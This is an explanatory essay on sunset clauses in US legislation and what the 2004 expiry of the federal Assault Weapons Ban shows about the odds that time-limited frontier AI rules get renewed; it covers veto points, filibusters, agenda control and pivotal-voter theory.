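# Sunset clauses and frontier AI rules: what the 2004 expiry of the US Assault Weapons Ban shows about lapse and renewal

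## What a sunset clause is and what it takes to keep a law alive

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most statutes have no such date and stay in force until there are enough votes to repeal them. Congress has put sunset clauses on tax cuts, surveillance powers and farm programmes, and some proposed US rules for frontier AI have them too. Those rules would require frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more computation than a threshold set in a bill or law, to hold a licence, undergo an audit or report to the government.

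In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic firearms, which the law called assault weapons, and gave the ban a ten-year sunset clause. Congress did not renew the ban, so it expired in September 2004.

An expiry date can make a rule much more likely to end and still leave renewal more likely than lapse, so the assault weapons ban's expiry in 2004 doesn't show that an AI rule with a sunset clause will end on its expiry date. Suppose that a permanent rule has a 5 percent chance of repeal over ten years, and that the same rule with a ten-year clause has a 30 percent chance of ending. The clause makes the rule six times as likely to end, but renewal is still more than twice as likely as lapse. The 25-point increase is the added risk that a supporter of the rule accepts by agreeing to the date. A company or an agency needs the 30 percent figure to plan for the eleventh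 year.

A law lapses when its expiry date passes without renewal. To renew it, the legislature passes a new law that continues the expiring rule, with or without changes. The new law can be very short. *Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker, 2020) describes how Congress extended parts of the federal aviation statutes in 2018 by replacing "2018" with "2023". Congress can also use renewal to rewrite a law, as it did with the Voting Rights Act and the USA PATRIOT Act.

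The default outcome is what the law will be if the legislature does nothing. A permanent statute stays in force by default. For a statute with a sunset clause, the default is whatever law remains after the expiry date, which may include older provisions. The Farm Bill, the main US farm statute, normally needs renewal every five years. If Congress leaves it expired for long enough, farm policy reverts to permanent provisions that date from 1938. Hardly anyone wants that, and Adler and Walker think this gives Congress ample reason to renew. An expired ban or licensing duty may have no older statute underneath it, in which case the conduct it restricted becomes legal.

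### Hard and soft expiry

Congress puts dates on two different things, and people call both "expired". One kind, a hard expiry, ends the duty, ban or power itself. For example, the Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish certain attacks on the government. It expired in 1801, and nobody could commit the offence after that.

In a soft expiry, an authorization expires but the programme usually continues because Congress still funds it. This can happen because three kinds of provision are separate. An enabling law creates an agency or programme and states its powers. An authorization of appropriations recommends how much money the programme should get, often for a fixed number of years. An appropriation provides the money. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 put an end date only on its authorization of appropriations, which ran through 2007. Congress failed to renew it. After an automatic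 one-year extension, Congress kept funding the programmes through ordinary funding bills until it passed a replacement law in 2015.

House and Senate rules generally restrict appropriations to purposes that an earlier law has authorized, but the Constitution does not require this. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that if Congress funds a programme without that authorization, the appropriation is itself a sufficient legal basis for continuing the programme, unless Congress has shown that it meant the programme to end. The chambers' rules are enforced only if a member objects, and Adler and Walker report that apparently no one does.

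Soft expiry is therefore routine. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), 1,447 authorizations of appropriations had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began, and 512 of them corresponded to activities that still received money that year, $494 billion in all. These figures cover only soft expiry dates, so they don't show that expiry dates in federal law are generally ineffective.

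A licensing or reporting duty would face hard expiry if the sunset clause applies to the duty itself. A developer's obligation to hold a licence comes from the text of a statute, so if that text expired, Congress could go on funding the licensing office but the office could not require anyone to apply. The result is different if the bill puts a date only on the agency's funding. Saturno notes that an agency's statutory duties survive the expiry of its authorization of appropriations, even when it lacks the money to carry them out. The first thing to find out about a time-limited AI bill is therefore which of its provisions the date applies to.

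### The route a renewal has to travel

Renewing a rule that expires automatically requires a new law, and Congress has no special procedure for passing one. The bill must get past the same veto points as any other bill. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a bill.

A bill goes first to a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill the chair does not choose usually goes no further, although party leaders sometimes bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval.

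In the House, the majority party's leaders then decide what reaches the floor, and they have two main routes. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates a bill for forty minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs a two-thirds vote to pass it, so this route suits bills that both parties can accept. For a contested bill, the leaders turn to the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee writes a special rule setting the terms of debate, and once the House adopts it, a simple majority can pass the bill. Members can bypass the leaders with a discharge petition, but they need 218 signatures, including some from the leaders' own party.

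Renewal is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can filibuster, prolonging debate or threatening to, until supporters invoke cloture. Sixteen senators must sign the cloture motion, which comes to a vote two session days later and needs three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, to pass. Supporters may have to do this twice, because the motion to take up a bill is also open to debate. In practice, 41 senators can stop a renewal that the other 59 want. Both chambers must also agree to identical text.

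Finally, the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and Congress typically accommodates the president's position earlier in the process.

Even a large majority can fall well short of these thresholds, as in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, reckons that the Democrats, with 56 Senate seats and an estimated 259 in the House, would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

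The 60-vote threshold is the requirement most likely to have changed by the time a law passed today comes up for renewal. The Senate sets this rule itself and has already lowered the threshold to a simple majority for nominations, in 2013, 2017 and 2025. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, reports that the incoming majority is divided over changing the filibuster itself. Budget bills can already avoid the filibuster through a procedure called reconciliation, which limits debate. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, describes how Republicans used it to pass the 2001 tax cuts. But any senator may object to provisions extraneous to the budget, and waiving the objection also takes a three-fifths vote. A duty to report on AI models would probably face that objection, because it would hardly affect federal spending or revenue.

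### Agenda control and must-pass bills

A committee chair or a House leader can stop a bill without winning a vote, simply by leaving it off the schedule. This power to decide whether a bill gets a vote is called agenda control, and it works even against a bill that most members would support. It also leaves little trace, since no member has to go on record against the bill. The Senate majority leader has less agenda control than House leaders do. The majority leader normally proposes what the Senate takes up, but a single senator can block the quick route, unanimous consent, by objecting, which forces a process of several days.

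Supporters of an expiring law often try to avoid a separate vote on renewing it by attaching the renewal to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as a bill to fund the government. Congressional procedure makes this fairly easy. The Senate seldom requires an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill, and the House, which does require it, can waive the requirement in a special rule. An appropriations act has the same legal force as any other statute, so a renewal included in one is as binding as a renewal passed alone.

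The 2008 Farm Bill outlasted its expiry date because Congress extended part of it in a temporary funding resolution, then extended the whole act through 2013. Congress passed a successor in 2014. A member who disliked a farm programme in the funding resolution could not vote against it without also voting against everything else in the resolution.

Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill makes it easier to pass but doesn't remove any of the veto points. A funding bill still needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and it still needs the president's approval. Someone also has to agree to include the renewal, and in the House that is usually a party leader. If a rule's opponents control the agenda, its renewal may be left out of every must-pass bill.

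### Where sunset clauses came from

The United States has had expiring laws since its founding. Kysar recalls that Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on military appropriations because it would force Congress to deliberate again, and that Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, including the Constitution, to expire after 19 years. The modern idea was narrower and aimed at regulatory agencies. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before joining the Supreme Court, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before the industries it regulated could capture it. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt was delighted by the suggestion but did not act on it.

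McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, traces the name and method of sunset laws to the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group whose attempts to reform the state's regulatory bodies had gone badly. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and by 1982 thirty-six states had one. The laws typically set a termination date and a procedure for reviewing the agency's record before that date. The date was meant to force the review. Legislators who had never found time to ask whether a licensing board did any good would have to ask, because the board would otherwise close.

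Results were mixed. Kysar cites an early newspaper report that Colorado had spent $212,000 on reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. By 1990 twelve of the thirty-six states had stopped using the process, for reasons that included its cost and heavy lobbying by the interests under review. But savings from closures are an unfair measure if the point was review, and according to the 1990 survey that McMurtry cites, the process also led to numerous changes in how agencies worked. Colorado still uses it. According to the Colorado General Assembly, legislators treat a bill to continue an agency like any other bill, and if none passes, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

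Congress considered a similar scheme for the whole federal government but never enacted one. It came closest with S. 2, a bill from Senator Edmund Muskie that in its final form required Congress to review most federal programmes at least once every ten years. The bill's history illustrates agenda control. Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee and opposed automatic termination, would not set a deadline for acting on the bill, and it moved only after he left for another committee. The Senate's majority leaders then hesitated, fearing that a filibuster or a presidential veto could end programmes that needed periodic renewal. In response, Muskie added a provision that let Congress fund a programme for one more year if its renewal met either obstacle. The Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 1 on October 11, 1978, three days before it was due to adjourn. The House referred it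 to two committees the next day and did nothing more.

Congress has instead continued to add expiration dates to individual laws. It sometimes does so because the problem looks temporary, and sometimes to win support for a measure that divides its members, as Kysar observes of the assault weapons ban. A sunset clause added to win votes does not necessarily come with a review of the law.

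## Why renewing a law takes more agreement than keeping one

A permanent rule stays in force unless its repeal clears every veto point, whereas a rule with a sunset clause lapses unless its renewal clears every veto point in time. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this default is the only difference between temporary and permanent laws, and that it matters so much because passing any law takes so much effort.

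An expiry date changes the outcome only when the veto points disagree about the rule. Neither renewal nor repeal can then pass, so a permanent rule stays in force and an expiring one lapses. If all the veto points favour the rule, it survives with or without an expiry date, and if they all oppose it, it ends either way. Judging a time-limited rule therefore requires estimating how likely each veto point is to accept renewal and how likely they are to agree with one another.

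American legislators saw early that renewing a law takes more agreement than keeping one. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison expected legislatures to put time limits on doubtful laws so that those laws would need renewal instead of repeal. Two years later, in the First Congress, he proposed a sunset clause for the Impost Act, a tariff law. Some members thought the clause unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry answered that without the clause, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Congress adopted the clause.

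### A worked example

Suppose a renewal must pass four veto points, and the decision-maker at each one favours the rule with probability 0.8. Decision-makers who favour the rule accept renewal and refuse repeal, and those who oppose it do the reverse.

If the four veto points decide independently, the chance that all of them accept renewal is 0.8^4, or 0.41. Lapse is then more likely than renewal, even though each veto point is four times as likely to favour the rule as to oppose it. A permanent version of the rule would end only if all four opposed it. The chance of that is 0.2^4, or 0.0016, so the permanent rule survives with probability 0.998. The difference of 59 percentage points between the two survival rates is the probability that the four disagree.

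If the four veto points always agree, both figures are 0.8 and the expiry date makes no difference. The table adds two other patterns in which each veto point still favours the rule 80 percent of the time.

| How the four veto points decide | Chance of renewal | Chance that a permanent rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 80% | 80% |
| They share one view half the time and otherwise decide independently | 60% | 90% |
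| They decide independently | 41% | 99.8% |
| Never more than one opposes the rule at a time | 20% | 100% |

In the second row, the sunset clause lowers the rule's chance of survival by about 30 percentage points, but renewal is still more likely than lapse. This doesn't require much agreement among the four veto points. If they share one view in just under a quarter of cases and decide independently in the rest, renewal is already as likely as lapse. If all four always decide independently, renewal is more likely than lapse only when each favours the rule with a probability above about 0.84. With six veto points, the threshold is 0.89.

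Because of party ties, real cases tend to fall near the top or the bottom of the table, depending on whether the rule divides the parties. If both parties favour the rule, those who could block renewal mostly agree to it, so renewal is easy. If the parties disagree, then even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the White House, the other usually has enough senators to filibuster. Whoever is in power, one side can therefore usually stop Congress from passing a law to renew or repeal the rule, which means it stays in force unless it has an expiry date.

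### Pivotal voters

The Senate often accepts neither renewal nor repeal, although the worked example treats it as a single veto point that accepts one or the other. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained why with a theory of pivotal voters, the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill survives a filibuster or a veto. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), he concluded that supermajority rules produce gridlock under both divided and unified government. He later set out the theory at length in *Pivotal Politics*.

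Brady and Volden, in *Revolving Gridlock*, explain the theory by lining up the 100 senators according to how much of a policy each wants. Moving the policy in either direction takes 60 votes, so the 41st senator from each end is pivotal. If the present policy lies in the gridlock region between those two senators, no bill can change it, because any change would leave at least 41 senators worse off. Congress can change policies outside this region. The threat of a veto widens the region on the president's side, where supporters of a change may need 67 votes instead of 60.

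The federal minimum wage was stuck in this way for most of the 1980s. In 1977 Congress had raised it in steps to $3.35 an hour. Under President Reagan, liberal senators had the votes to filibuster a cut but not to override a veto of an increase. In September 1988 an attempt to end a filibuster against an increase got 53 votes, seven too few. The deadlock ended in 1989, after inflation had eroded the wage's value so far that it fell outside the gridlock region.

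Under a sunset clause, Congress has to compare any new bill with having no rule, instead of with the current rule. Suppose that a rule's strength runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10, and that the present rule is at 8. Renewal needs the vote of a senator who wants a rule of strength 3 and prefers whichever policy is closer to that. Expiry would put the policy at 0, three points away, so the senator will accept a renewal at any strength up to 6 but block one at 8. A senator who wanted a rule of strength 5 would accept the full rule, because 8 is closer to 5 than 0 is. A senator who wanted no rule would reject any renewal, and the rule would lapse.

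The same senators have less power over a permanent rule. To weaken it from 8, they need the consent of the pivotal senator on the other side, and if that senator wants a rule of 8 or more, it stays at 8. The expiry date replaces a secure rule of 8 with a negotiation over a rule between 3 and 6. Brady and Volden expect the outcome to depend on who sets the agenda and who is more patient, and they note that a filibustering minority is often the more patient side. A deadline that ends the rule gives its supporters even more reason to settle.

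In *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation*, Oh (2015) applies this kind of analysis to temporary laws on homeland security, guns and taxes, and treats expectations of renewal as being as important as renewal itself. For example, a company that expects a rule to lapse has less reason to spend money on complying with it in later years.

In lecture notes for the course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik lists some of what Krehbiel's theory leaves out: parties, interest groups, spending on particular districts, and the majority party's control of the agenda. Tests against the record of lawmaking have also given the theory only limited support. It is most useful here as a minimum condition for renewal. Renewal fails if a pivotal legislator prefers no rule to every version on offer, but even a version that all the pivotal legislators would accept can fail because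 a party leader never schedules a vote.

### Who gains from a bad default

An expiry date can also work in a rule's favour. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a level set by law, called the reversion point. The voters can't hold out for the budget they prefer, because only the official may propose one.

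Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of $100 million and judges other budgets by how far they are from that amount. If rejection would leave spending at $80 million, this voter will approve up to $120 million. If rejection would leave nothing at all, the voter will approve up to $200 million. The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to approve.

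Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with much lower spending. This is good evidence that the default affects the bargain, although it comes from local spending votes, not Congress.

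Romer and Rosenthal applied their result to sunset legislation, with a 1976 Senate bill in mind. The bill, a forerunner of Muskie's, would have made Congress reauthorize federal programmes at least every five years. Its sponsors hoped to eliminate wasteful programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen agencies whose work most members wanted to continue. Committees overloaded with reviews might become lax, and members would then approve a generous budget rather than let the programme close.

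A sunset clause helps a rule in this way only if the rule's supporters control the proposal and the pivotal legislators would rather accept a generous renewal than let the rule lapse. The Farm Bill meets the second condition because an unpopular 1938 law takes effect again if it lapses, but a ban or a licensing duty usually doesn't meet it. Opponents of a ban or duty get what they want if Congress does nothing, so they are the ones who can threaten to let it expire.

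Some newer theory suggests that the default may matter less than who makes the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each fitted to the policy that the previous vote left in place. When there are many ways to vary a policy or divide its benefits, the setter in the model gets exactly the outcome he or she wants, whatever the initial default. A congressional leader facing an expiry date rarely has such freedom, because each vote would take time and could meet a filibuster. The result is still a reason to ask who will control the agenda in the year a rule expires before counting votes.

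### Trades, must-pass bills and missed deadlines

Legislators who can block a renewal can also demand concessions for letting it through. They may ask for a weaker rule, as in the example of the senator who would accept strength 6, or for something unrelated. This bargaining makes some kind of renewal more likely than the 0.41 in the worked example, but the renewed rule may be much weaker. Kysar argues that the bargaining extends to interest groups, since a law that is always about to expire lets members of Congress extract more from those who depend on it. Members who benefit in this way have a reason to keep renewing the law rather than make it permanent.

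An expiry date also shifts power from the executive to the legislature. A president can veto the repeal of a permanent rule, but can't use a veto to save a rule that Congress fails to renew. Baugus and Bose, in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, describe state sunset laws as a key tool for legislatures that governors would otherwise dominate. An expiry date also gives critics a chance to challenge the rule. Lauenroth recounts that before Congress renewed the foreign surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2024, revelations that FBI personnel had misused it led to calls to end it altogether.

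Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill can greatly raise its chances. Suppose three-quarters of those who would block a separate renewal would let it through as part of a funding bill. Each of the four veto points then accepts with probability 0.95 instead of 0.80, and the chance that all four accept rises from 0.41 to 0.81. If one of them is a House leader who decides what goes into the bill and includes only what he or she favours, the chance rises only to 0.69.

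Opponents of a permanent rule can use the same bills. Adler and Walker note that Congress has sometimes restricted agencies' powers through riders, provisions attached to funding legislation, although riders are better at stopping an agency from acting than at updating its powers. A permanent rule can therefore remain law even when the agency cannot enforce it, so the 0.998 in the worked example overstates how safe such a rule is in practice.

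An expiring rule can lapse through neglect alone. If congressional leaders have a 90 percent chance of finding time for a bill, four veto points that always agree will renew the rule 72 percent of the time instead of 80. A permanent rule's chance of survival rises to 82 percent, because repeal takes time too. Supporters of an expiring rule can reduce the risk with a short extension. In late 2005, Congress had not settled the future of the USA PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions, so it extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. Inattention can also help an expiring rule because, as Gersen points out, members may examine a renewal less closely than they would a new law.

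Renewal can fail even when neither party wants the law to lapse. Callander and Martin (2025) model a legislature whose policies work less well as conditions change and so need repair. The majority uses its control of proposals to ask for more than a repair, the minority obstructs to gain an electoral advantage, and sometimes no repair passes. An approaching expiry date gives the majority the same chance to ask for more and the minority the same chance to obstruct.

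### Why opponents ask for an expiry date

The theories so far take the default as given, but legislators know that a law they pass may become the next default. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model how this affects their votes. Two players repeatedly choose between two policies. Their preferences change over time, and the current policy continues unless both agree to change it. Each player therefore votes partly to secure a good default for later. For instance, fiscal conservatives may refuse extra spending that they favour in a recession, because they expect liberals to block any cut after the recovery. Even two players with very similar preferences can behave like opponents, and if they care enough about the future, policy may never change.

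A larger required majority makes this worse. It moves the deciding voters further apart and gives each of them more reason to protect the default, since changing it later will be harder. In a later article, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), Dziuda and Loeper conclude that earlier work underestimated how much checks and balances slow change. If they are right, a permanent rule is harder to change than Krehbiel's theory implies.

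An automatic sunset removes this incentive because the law returns to the same fixed default however the players vote today, so they can vote for what they want now. Dziuda and Loeper prove that, for a broad class of preferences, a fixed default leaves the players better off on average over a long enough series of decisions. But they prove this only for the better of the two possible defaults, which may not be "no rule." They also construct a case in which the players do better under the inherited default, because each side gives way on matters that the other cares about more.

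Their model also explains why some laws get sunset clauses and others don't. Suppose both players want a new policy now, but one expects to want it gone later. If the future harm that player expects outweighs the present benefit, the other player has to offer a sunset clause to get the policy. Otherwise, the reluctant player will accept a permanent policy, so the other will refuse to include a clause. By this logic, supporters concede expiry dates mainly on rules that opponents already expect to want gone, so a high rate of lapse among such rules would partly reflect opposition that existed from the start.

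## How the assault weapons ban got its expiry date and why it ended in 2004

Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, put the ten-year limit into her assault weapons ban in 1993, when she did not yet have the votes to pass it. By 2004 a majority of senators had voted to extend the ban for another ten years, President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, and about two-thirds of Americans wanted one. The ban lapsed anyway because House leaders never let members vote on renewing it.

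### What the law banned

Congress passed the ban as part of a large crime bill, *Public Law 103-322*, which President Bill Clinton signed on September 13, 1994. The ban made it a crime to manufacture, transfer or possess a "semiautomatic assault weapon". A semiautomatic gun reloads itself after each shot but fires only once per pull of the trigger. Machine guns, which keep firing while the trigger is held, already faced tighter federal restrictions.

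The law banned 19 models by name, including the Colt AR-15, the Uzi and the TEC-9, along with copies of them. It also banned guns by their features. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, a rifle was covered if it could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a threaded barrel that could take one) and a grenade launcher. Pistols and shotguns had similar lists. A manufacturer could therefore still sell a rifle with a detachable magazine and a pistol grip if the rifle had none of the other four features and did not copy a named model.

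Because of the test, the two sides disagreed about how much the law banned. Supporters usually said it banned 19 guns. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Public Safety and Recreational Firearms Use Protection Act* (1994), Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, cited correspondence with the federal firearms bureau that put the number at about 180 under similar Senate wording.

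The law also banned magazines that held more than ten rounds, but only those made after September 13, 1994. People could keep or sell the guns and magazines they already legally owned. If someone claimed that a large magazine was exempt, the government had to prove otherwise, and a missing serial number counted in the owner's favour. An appendix exempted about 650 hunting and sporting guns by name, and police forces could still buy the banned models. Americans already owned an estimated one million assault rifles, and Feinstein told the Los Angeles Times, in *Feinstein Faces Fight for Diluted Gun Bill* (1993), that her bill amounted to "a freeze" that would not take any of them off the streets.

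A single line in section 110105 said that the ban and the changes it made to the criminal code would be repealed ten years after enactment. This was a hard expiry, meaning that the definitions, prohibitions and penalties would all end together on September 13, 2004.

Congress also told the Attorney General to study the ban's effect on violent crime and drug trafficking and to report within 30 months, by March 1997. That was seven and a half years before the ban expired, and nothing in the law connected the two dates. In 1993 the Los Angeles Times had described a version in which the ban would expire after a decade if a federal study proved it ineffective. The clause that Congress enacted had no such condition, so the ban would end on the same day even if the study found that it saved lives. Congress also did not have to hold a hearing first, which Colorado's sunset law required of that state's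 legislators.

### What the ten-year limit bought

In October 1991, the day after a gunman killed 22 people in a Texas cafeteria, the House rejected a ban on assault weapons and large magazines by 247 votes to 177, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Assault Rifles, Big Ammo Clips Dies in House*. Two years later, Feinstein tried to combine two existing Senate proposals into one that could win the 60 votes needed to overcome a Republican filibuster. She dropped a provision letting the federal firearms bureau ban new models as they appeared, and added the list of exempt sporting guns. She also added the ten-year sunset clause as a concession to critics who said the ban would do nothing about crime.

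The National Rifle Association (NRA), the leading US gun-rights group, later gave a similar account of the bargain. In *Beware of Continued Attempts To Extend Clinton Gun Ban* (2004), its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, told members that the ban's sponsors could pass it only after agreeing to the sunset. The NRA was not a party to that agreement. Its officials had met Feinstein in 1993, and both sides said they found no common ground. Neither account names a senator who made the expiry date a condition of support, so it looks like a general offer to undecided members of Congress rather than a trade with a particular one.

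The ban went through three votes of its own, and the crime bill that carried it went through three more.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1993 | Senate | Kill the ban amendment | Refused, 51–49 |
| November 17, 1993 | Senate | Add the ban to the crime bill | Agreed, 56–43 |
| November 19, 1993 | Senate | Pass the crime bill | Passed, 95–4 |
| May 5, 1994 | House | Pass the ban as a separate bill | Passed, 216–214 |
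| August 21, 1994 | House | Approve the final crime bill, including the ban | Passed, 235–195 |
| August 25, 1994 | Senate | End debate on the final crime bill | Agreed, 61–38 |

Press accounts often confuse the two sets of votes. Good Morning America's *Understanding the 1994 assault weapons ban and why it ended* gives the Senate vote as 95–4, but that was the vote on the entire crime bill. PBS NewsHour's *Limiting Assault Weapons Was Uphill Battle for Feinstein, Democrats* (2012) places the 61–38 vote in a conference committee, but Voteview's *Key Vote 103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 689* lists it as the Senate's vote to end debate. An NPR article carried by Michigan Public says the ban received 52 Senate votes on its way into the 1994 law, but Vote Smart records 56. Fifty-two senators voted to extend the ban in 2004.

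The ban nearly failed twice. The first Senate vote came close to midnight, on a motion by the Republican leader, Bob Dole. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Virtual Ban on Handguns for Juveniles* describes senators crowding around the clerks to watch the count. Dole would have won if two senators had changed sides. In the House, one member changing sides would have produced a tie, which would have defeated the bill. Both parties were divided, with 38 Republicans voting for the ban and 77 Democrats voting against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 156*.

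Nobody can say how many of these votes the ten-year limit won, because Feinstein offered it together with the exempt list and the protection for existing owners. But the House passed the ban by only two votes, so the limit was decisive if it persuaded even one member who would otherwise have voted no.

Control of the House agenda helped the ban in 1994. Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, opposed the ban and wrote a dissent to accompany his own committee's bill. The Rules Committee still sent the bill to the floor, under a rule that allowed two hours of debate and no amendments. The committee also refused a Republican request for a vote on a substitute that would have replaced the ban with mandatory prison terms for gun crimes. Brooks later tried and failed to have the ban removed from the final crime bill.

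Putting the ban in the crime bill also helped it pass. A senator who disliked the ban had to weigh it against more than $9 billion to hire police officers and another $9 billion to build prisons, in an election year when voters were worried about crime. The ban had won 56 votes by itself, while the motion to end debate on the final bill won 61, one more than the 60 it needed.

### The Senate votes to extend the ban

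By the time the ban came up for renewal, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Supporters of the ban had introduced several competing bills, some of which would have extended it, one of which would have made it permanent, and others of which would have widened it to cover more weapons. Some Republicans supported an extension. Michael Castle of Delaware introduced an extension bill in the House, and John Warner of Virginia joined Feinstein in sponsoring one on the Senate floor.

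Feinstein and Warner offered a ten-year extension of the ban as an amendment to the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a bill that most opponents of the ban wanted. The bill would have shielded gun makers and dealers from lawsuits over crimes that other people committed with their products. On March 2, 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add the amendment, according to the official tally reproduced in NRA-ILA's *Roll Call Vote On Feinstein Amendment ("Assault Weapons" Ban Extension)* (2004).

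The vote did not follow party lines exactly. NRA-ILA's *Vote On Feinstein Amendment* (2004) lists the Republicans Richard Lugar and Peter Fitzgerald in favour and the Democrat Zell Miller against. Ben Nighthorse Campbell of Colorado cast the last vote that saved the ban in November 1993, when he was a Democrat. By 2004 he was a Republican, and he voted against extending it.

For the next six months, supporters said they had the votes in the Senate. In *Gun Profits for Votes*, Feinstein (2004) wrote that 52 senators would reauthorize the ban if the measure reached the floor. But 52 votes had been enough in March only because the amendment needed a simple majority. Senators had already agreed on a list of amendments and a timetable for voting on them, as the majority leader, Bill Frist, explained that morning in the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 108th Congress, Second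 Session* (2004). Opponents could have filibustered a separate renewal bill, and supporters would then have needed eight more votes to end debate.

The White House did not help the amendment. Senator John McCain, who was offering a separate amendment that day on background checks at gun shows, complained that the administration had previously supported his proposal but now wanted a "clean bill", without amendments. A clean bill would also have excluded the ban's extension, which Bush said he supported.

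After the Senate added the extension to the liability bill, the NRA withdrew its support, and the Senate defeated the bill the same day. The NRA gave up legal protection for the gun industry that year, but it could seek that protection again in any later Congress. If the bill had become law with the extension, the ban would have lasted until 2014. Instead, the ban had six months left, and its opponents did not have to pass anything to end it.

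The liability bill mattered a great deal to the gun lobby, but it was not a must-pass bill. A funding bill would have been much harder to abandon, but the extension's supporters would have needed Republican leaders to cooperate in adding it to one.

### The House leaders refuse a vote

The House never voted on Castle's bill. On September 8, Feinstein told the Senate that the House could pass the extension. The next day, four days before the ban expired, House Majority Leader Tom DeLay said "We don't have the votes", according to David Paul Kuhn's CBS News report *No Gunfight On Capitol Corral*. Critics replied that DeLay's own party decided what the House voted on.

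DeLay's count was plausible, since a Republican House had voted to repeal the ban in 1996. But it is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone, because House leaders gave it as their reason for not holding one and Bush had not asked members to change sides. Carolyn McCarthy, a New York Democrat who ran for Congress after a gunman killed her husband on a commuter train, contrasted this with Bush's push for his Medicare bill. She recalled that he telephoned members all evening while House leaders held the vote open for hours.

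Bush endorsed the ban during his 2000 campaign and never withdrew that support. Feinstein said in the Senate on September 8, 2004, that she had asked Bush to persuade the Speaker of the House to schedule a vote and had received no response (Congressional Record, *Sacrifices of Our Military Men and Women*). On the day the ban expired, Bush's press secretary, Scott McClellan, said that the president's position had not changed but that "he does not set the legislative timetable" (GW Hatchet, *Assault weapon ban expires*).

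Bush's promise to sign an extension carried little political risk while House leaders were blocking it. Kristen Rand of the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the issue "a double-edged sword" for him, because signing would anger gun owners and refusing would anger the police. He didn't have to choose unless a bill reached him, and he did nothing to get one through Congress. He might well have signed one, but his stated support is not strong evidence that he would have.

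Frist gave two reasons for not holding another Senate vote. His spokeswoman, Amy Call, said it made little sense for the Senate to pass something the House had said it would not consider. Frist himself told reporters that "the will of the American people is consistent with letting it expire". But a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found that 68 percent of Americans, and a third of NRA members, wanted Congress to renew the ban. Neither chamber voted in September, so no member had to go on record against a measure that most Americans supported.

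Supporters also had little time, because Congress returned from its summer break on September 7 with, by NRA-ILA's count, four working days left before the ban expired. A determined Senate minority could have used up all four by requiring two cloture motions. Supporters would have needed to get a renewal moving by early summer, or to win agreement on a short extension like the one Congress later gave the USA PATRIOT Act.

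The House majority leaders stopped the renewal by using their control of the agenda to keep the extension off the floor. Frist's office cited the House's refusal as its reason for not acting, and the White House pointed to the congressional leaders' decision not to hold a vote. The House leaders' consent alone would not have saved the ban, because the extension would still have faced an uncertain House vote and a possible filibuster in the Senate, where it had 52 known supporters. Of the House leaders, the full House, the Senate and the president, only the president had agreed to the extension in advance.

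The ban expired at 12:01 a.m. on Monday, September 13, 2004. Some of the restrictions survived through fallback authority, meaning other laws that keep part of a rule's effect in place after it lapses. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, explained in *Semiautomatic Assault Weapon (SAW) Ban* (2004) that the Gun Control Act still barred imports of guns without a sporting purpose, which included most assault weapons. Seven states also still had their own bans. But US manufacturers could make the weapons again, and dealers could sell civilians guns and magazines stamped for police use only. The manufacturer ArmaLite had been offering customers coupons for a free flash suppressor to fit to their rifles once the ban ended.

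### The gun lobby and the gun-control groups

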